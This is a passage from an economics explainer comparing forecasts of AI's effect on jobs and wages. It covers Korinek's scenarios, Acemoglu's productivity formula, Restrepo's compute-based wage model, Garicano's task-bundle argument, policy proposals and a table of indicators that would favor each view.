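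The three scenarios barely differ until after 2027, so today's low unemployment is consistent with all of them.

### If automation was too slow

Someone who thinks the country automated too little would expect AI to raise productivity, and people to spend the extra income on things that other people make. Furman's forecast of about 2.5 percent annual productivity growth fits this view. For employment to hold steady, spending has to keep up with that growth. To keep unemployment from rising, output must grow by about 2.8 percent a year if the labor force grows by 0.3 percent, but only 2.3 percent if it shrinks by 0.2 percent. A shrinking labor force therefore makes it easier to adopt AI without raising unemployment, although it also means fewer people have wages to spend.

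The spending also has to go toward work that people still do. Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job* cites the economist Alex Imas, who expects people to spend more on teaching, care, hospitality and live performance as AI makes other things cheap. In experiments, people paid extra for a product that others couldn't have, and this premium fell by half when a machine had made it. This is some evidence that buyers value human work for its own sake, but it doesn't show whether a laid-off financial analyst would become a nurse or what she would earn.

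Even if enough new jobs appear, displaced workers could still face the decades-long "short run" that Furman warned about.

### If automation was excessive

Acemoglu's view implies that AI will displace workers and bring modest gains if it saves little on each task, mostly replaces people and creates few new tasks. Korinek and colleagues tried a similar case, keeping the reach, use and savings of the substantial scenario but assuming that 90 percent of AI use replaces people, that no new tasks appear, that changing occupations is very hard and that the supply of capital responds weakly.

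GDP still ends up 7.2 percent higher than it would be without AI, close to the 8.3 percent in the original scenario. But workers' total income falls by an amount equal to 4.3 percent of GDP, whereas in the original scenario it rises slightly. Keeping cognitive workers' income where it would have been without AI would take 84 percent of the gain in GDP.

Capital matters because AI needs chips and data centers. If these are scarce, their owners can charge more and keep most of what AI saves. If suppliers can easily build more, competition lowers prices and more of the gain reaches workers. In the substantial scenario, the average wage is 1.6 percent lower than without AI when capital is hard to expand, and 5.6 percent higher when capital is unlimited at the going rate.

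The effect on workers also depends on how many new tasks emerge. In the substantial scenario, AI takes over 9 percent of the economy's tasks. Workers lose about 7 percent of their tasks on balance if 25 new tasks emerge for every 100 automated, and none if 100 do. This is why Acemoglu cares so much about what kind of AI companies build.

He doesn't predict mass unemployment, because he expects AI to spread slowly. In the 2026 essay that Huxiu published, he gives the example of speech recognition. The program Dragon NaturallySpeaking reached 95 percent accuracy in 1997, but consumers got little from the technology for two decades because of corporate takeovers, poor marketing choices and compatibility problems.

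### If demand and bargaining power decide

In the Economic Policy Institute's view, AI will raise most workers' living standards if unemployment stays low and workers can bargain for a share of the gains. Predicting whether this will happen requires predicting politics, including what Congress will do about unions and the minimum wage. The outcome also depends on employers still needing workers, because a union can't bargain for much if AI can do its members' jobs for less.

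In Korinek and colleagues' model, slower pay adjustment keeps cognitive workers' pay higher but leaves more of them unemployed. In the extreme scenario, if pay adjusts immediately, they earn 42 percent less than they would without AI, but only 2.6 percent are unemployed. If pay adjusts very slowly, they earn 2.8 percent more than without AI, but 24 percent are unemployed.

EPI's economists would reject that trade-off, because they think many employers pay workers less than they are worth to the business and could pay more without cutting jobs. That may be true of most employers now, but it would be less true if AI reduced what an employer gains from each worker. The model also leaves out any effect of job losses on spending, which EPI thinks governments should address first.

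### If AI can do nearly all work

A fourth view is that AI will become able to do almost everything people do, so the history of specialized machines is a poor guide. According to Chicago Booth Review, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that within five years AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent. Elon Musk has said that in a good future "probably none of us will have a job." Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft predicted that AI would fully automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months, which is a forecast about tasks rather than unemployment.

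iFeng's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪：AI可能会造成大规模、长期性的岗位流失* (2026) reports an essay of June 2026 in which Amodei argued that lasting job losses may be inherent in a technology that copies human thinking so broadly. Puri (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years*, reports a milder version from November, in which AI could replace some entry-level white-collar jobs within five years.

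The two parts of Amodei's original forecast are hard to reconcile. If a fifth of cognitive jobs are entry-level, half of those entry-level jobs would be about 6 percent of all jobs. If none of the people who lost them found other work, unemployment would rise from the current 4 percent to 10 percent, the bottom of his range. For unemployment to reach 20 percent, AI would also have to eliminate many experienced workers' jobs.

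In Korinek and colleagues' model, unemployment passes 10 percent only in the extreme scenario, where the economy is growing 15 percent a year by 2030. Unemployment could reach that level with less AI if layoffs reduced spending, as in "The AI Layoff Trap." But Amodei's forecast would still require either extraordinary growth or a severe drop in demand.

Many people close to the technology expect much less. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* compares the forecasts of economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group expects annual GDP growth of 2.5 percent by 2030 and only the small decline in labor force participation that an aging population would bring anyway. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg 2026) reports that the head of economics, Peter McCrory,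 saw no significant effect of AI on the American labor market. But his finding is about the present, so it can't refute a forecast about the next few years. He also coauthored the three scenarios, one of which comes close to what Amodei fears.

AI executives have mixed incentives when they forecast AI's effect on jobs, because alarming forecasts make their products sound powerful but reassuring ones may help sell shares. According to iFeng, several executives began to emphasize productivity over job losses as their companies prepared to go public.

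### Restrepo on pay when computers can do everything

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) works out what would happen to pay in the long run if computers could do every kind of work and computing power kept growing. Restrepo, who often writes with Acemoglu, has been on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025.

He calls some work "bottleneck" work, because the economy can't keep growing without more of it. Energy production, logistics and science are likely examples. Computers eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, although people may do some of it alongside them. The rest is "supplementary" work, which the economy can grow without expanding. It perhaps includes crafts, hospitality and academic economics, and some of it may still be done only by people.

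Once computers do the bottleneck work, a person is worth the computing power that she saves:

hourly wage = value of what one unit of computing power produces × units needed to replace the worker for an hour

If the computing power needed to replace an electrician for an hour could otherwise produce $60 worth of goods, the electrician earns $60 an hour. A worker whose job could be automated but hasn't been earns less than the cost of the computing power that would replace her, since otherwise firms would automate the job.

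Suppose it would take 100 units of computing power to replace all workers, and each unit produces $1 of output. The table shows what happens as the economy builds more units.

| Computing power | Total output | Workers' income | Labor's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $200 | $100 | 50% |
| 900 | $1,000 | $100 | 10% |
| 9,900 | $10,000 | $100 | 1% |

Workers receive almost none of the income, yet they are no poorer than in the first row. Restrepo finds that average pay is higher than it was before AI could do everything. The model has no unemployment, because pay adjusts until everyone has work. Someone could therefore agree with Amodei about what AI will be able to do and still reject his unemployment forecast.

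The result depends on the assumption that the computing power needed to replace each worker eventually stops falling. If programmers kept finding ways to do the same work with less computing power, pay would keep falling too. An average can also hide large losses for some people, whose work might be so cheap to replace that they couldn't live on the pay, just as horses' work came to be worth less than their upkeep.

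Restrepo and Imas disagree about whether human contact protects jobs. Restrepo argues that enough computing power could make up for the lack of a human touch. He asks whether a patient would insist on a human therapist if an AI was as skilled as the world's best, knew the patient perfectly and never got tired. But Imas's experiments suggest that some customers value human involvement for its own sake. If so, better performance won't persuade them to choose an AI.

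Restrepo's model does not include a timeline. By his figures, existing computers can perform about 10²¹ operations a second, and a human brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. If replacing a person took as much computing power as a brain has, those computers could replace between 1,000 and 100,000 people. AI may need far less computing power for most jobs, but the calculation shows why the supply of chips could limit how fast AI replaces workers even after it can do their jobs.

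### Acemoglu's 2024 estimate, then and now

The best-known low estimate of AI's effect on productivity is by Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, which he first released in 2024. It multiplies four numbers:

productivity gain = share of tasks AI can affect × share of those worth automating × saving on labor costs × labor's share of costs

MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists the values Daron Acemoglu used. AI could affect 20 percent of tasks, and within ten years firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23 percent of those, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. It would cut labor costs on those tasks by 27 percent, and labor was 53.5 percent of the total cost. Multiplying 4.6, 27, and 53.5 percent gives a gain in total factor productivity of 0.66 percent over ten years, or about 0.07 percent a year.

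Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula in 2024 and got 6.8 percent. They assumed that AI could affect 60 percent of tasks, that half of those would be worth automating, and that the saving would be 40 percent. Each of their inputs was at most three times Acemoglu's, but multiplying them together made the result ten times as large.

Economists can now compare the inputs to Acemoglu's estimate with newer data. One input, a 27 percent cost saving from AI, is the average of two early experiments (Adhikari 2026, *The AI Productivity Gap*). In one, professional writers using AI finished about 40 percent faster, and in the other, call-center workers using it resolved 14 percent more problems an hour. More recent trials and data from companies that use AI heavily suggest savings of 26 to 36 percent, which would leave this input about the same or raise it by up to a third.

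Anthropic's usage data suggest a far larger time saving: people finish tasks 9 to 12 times as fast with Claude. But people choose tasks they expect Claude to do well, and Claude estimated how long the work would have taken without it. Adhikari suspects that AI's improvement since the early experiments explains part of the difference, and that the true saving is between the two estimates.

AI adoption has been faster than Acemoglu's inputs implied. Korinek and colleagues estimate that by mid-2026 AI was affecting about 14 percent of tasks and that people were using it about a tenth of the time they did those tasks. Use can be this low even though 18 percent of firms, with 32 percent of employees, were using AI in late 2025, because most firms use it lightly or not at all, as Carollo and colleagues also find.

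The next table reruns the formula with these numbers. It is an illustration, not a forecast.

| | Acemoglu's ten-year forecast | Use in mid-2026 | If use rose to Acemoglu's rate | Substantial scenario, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI affects | 20% | 14% | 14% | 30% |
| Share of those done with AI | 23% | 10% | 23% | 40% |
| Saving | 27% | 26–36% | 26–36% | 36% |
| Labor's share of costs | 53.5% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
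| Productivity gain | 0.66% | 0.2–0.3% | 0.5–0.7% | 2.6% |

By this calculation, AI had delivered between a third and nearly half of Acemoglu's estimated ten-year gain in about two years. If use rose to his figure of 23 percent and nothing else changed, his estimate would be about right. It looks too low mainly because AI can do more kinds of work than it could in 2024 and firms have eight more years to adopt it.

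We can infer little about jobs even from the gain in the last column, because the formula gives the same result whether AI helps a worker finish sooner or replaces her, as long as it saves the same amount.

### Messy jobs and long tasks

AI agents can now finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Whether the agents can replace the people who do such tasks depends on what else those people do. Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu argue in their 2026 book *Messy Jobs* that most jobs are bundles of tasks that the same person has to do.

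Garicano, Li and Wu, in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, the working paper behind the book, focus on how much it costs to separate a task from the rest of a job. Booking flights was easy to separate from the rest of a travel agent's work. Employment of travel agents has fallen by more than 60 percent since its peak in the dot-com years, according to Silicon Continent, the newsletter in which Garicano summarizes the argument. Those who remain plan complicated or luxurious trips, and average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87 percent of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99 percent in 2025. (Some of that rise may only mean that the worst-paid agents left.)

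An accountant's work is harder to divide. She applies tax law to a particular client, signs the audit and takes the blame if the audit is wrong. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects 5 percent more accountants and auditors by 2034 but 6 percent fewer bookkeeping clerks.

Wu also studied a customer service company in Hangzhou, China, that had used a specialized AI model for two years. The company still needed people to notice what customers weren't saying and to keep complaints from ending up on social media. A manager said that passing conversations between AI and people would cost too much, because the company couldn't tell in advance which calls would become difficult.

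AI that can complete long tasks weakens part of this argument. A day of software work bundles planning, writing code, testing it and fixing what fails. An agent that does the whole sequence avoids the losses from handing work over between steps. Similarly, if a radiologist reads a scan better after studying the patient's record, an AI could study the record too.

Software may be an unusually easy case, though. In a summary of Garicano's ideas, Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance lists jobs made up of clean tasks with checkable results among those AI threatens most. Tests can show within minutes whether a program works, but a company may not know for years whether it hired the right manager.

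Garicano's argument about authority is stronger because it doesn't depend on what AI can do. Managers settle disputes that contracts don't cover, such as when an electrician and a plumber need the same wall on the same day. People accept these decisions partly because they can fire or sue whoever made them. Courts and licensing boards would have to change before an AI could take that role.

But an occupation can survive even if most of the people in it lose their jobs. Suppose an accountant spends 80 percent of her time preparing documents and 20 percent advising clients and signing. If AI does all the preparation, she can serve five times as many clients, and firms will need only a fifth as many accountants unless demand grows. Furman's estimate for the Council of Economic Advisers implies a slightly smaller reduction, from about 35 people to ten.

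The entry-level jobs that worry Amodei are also the ones bundles protect least, because beginners often do the preparation while senior colleagues advise and sign. Garicano accepts that AI is disrupting junior careers. He rejects the claim that half of these jobs will disappear within five years, but his theory doesn't predict how many will.

### Proposals for AI that raises demand for workers

Acemoglu thinks technology companies prefer automation for reasons unrelated to what would be most useful. In the Huxiu essay, he blames their habit of making money from software and advertising, a market that a few firms dominate, an ideological attachment to superhuman machines and a low opinion of human skills. He makes four proposals:

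- The government would tax labor and capital at the same rate, so that firms had no tax reason to prefer machines.
- It would subsidize demonstration projects for AI that helps workers. (ITIF wants demonstrations too, but for robots.)
- It would tax digital advertising, to weaken the dominant companies.
- It would help create markets for high-quality data, so that experts could sell the knowledge that specialized tools need.

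Amodei's proposals in the essay reported by iFeng mostly cushion job losses. He supports better labor statistics, training subsidies, and insurance for workers who have to take lower-paid jobs because of AI. If demand for human labor fell permanently, he would add a basic income, funded by taxes on AI companies or capital gains, and investment accounts that gave everyone a share of the wealth.

He also supports tax credits for companies that keep their workers, which would raise demand for labor directly. But companies would also collect the credit for people they were going to keep anyway. If a company with 100 employees planned to lay off five, a credit of $1,000 per employee would cost the government $100,000 to save at most five jobs, or at least $20,000 per job.

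Any attempt to favor AI that helps workers needs a way to recognize it. Anthropic's data show whether people delegate work to Claude or work with it, and about half of its chatbot's use looks like delegation. But working with AI can also eliminate jobs by making each worker more productive. If a tool makes 100 insurance adjusters 25 percent more productive, 80 of them can handle the same claims. If the number of claims rises by 10 percent, the company needs 88 adjusters, 12 fewer than before.

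A better question is whether AI lets people do work they couldn't do before. In Garicano's example, a nurse practitioner with AI support can treat cases that used to need a doctor. That makes her more valuable, although it may reduce demand for doctors. A government funding demonstration projects could give a tool to randomly chosen workplaces and check a year later whether they employed more people, paid them more or gave them a wider range of work than workplaces without it.

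### Observations that would favor each view

| View | Would favor it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Automation has been too slow | Several years of productivity growth near 2.5 percent, with rising real pay and a steady share of 25–54-year-olds in work | Fast productivity growth while that share falls |
| Automation has been excessive | Firms replace many people with AI, but total factor productivity barely rises | Large savings, or new kinds of work that employ the people AI displaces |
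| Demand and bargaining power decide | With similar AI use, workers do well where unemployment is low or unions are strong, and badly elsewhere | Pay and jobs decline in exposed occupations even where workers are in a strong position |
| AI will do nearly all work | Very fast growth while experienced office workers lose jobs and AI takes over new tasks as soon as they appear | AI stops improving at long tasks, or employers keep hiring for jobs whose tasks AI can do |

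The table omits a falling labor share because three of the four views could explain it. Productivity helps distinguish those views. If labor's share falls while productivity stagnates, AI is probably replacing people without saving much. If it falls while output grows by 5 or 10 percent a year, AI is doing a large part of the economy's work.

Another useful measure is how long displaced workers take to find new jobs. Korinek and colleagues surveyed nearly 11,000 American adults about AI and told them that a job search normally takes about three months. The median respondent expected someone displaced by AI to need about eight months to find a job in a new occupation.

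A recession would make all of these signs harder to interpret, because unemployment would rise regardless of AI's effect on jobs. The test would be whether office workers could find jobs after spending recovered. If they couldn't, weak demand would no longer explain their unemployment. In the 1960s, unemployment that many people blamed on machines fell once spending grew.
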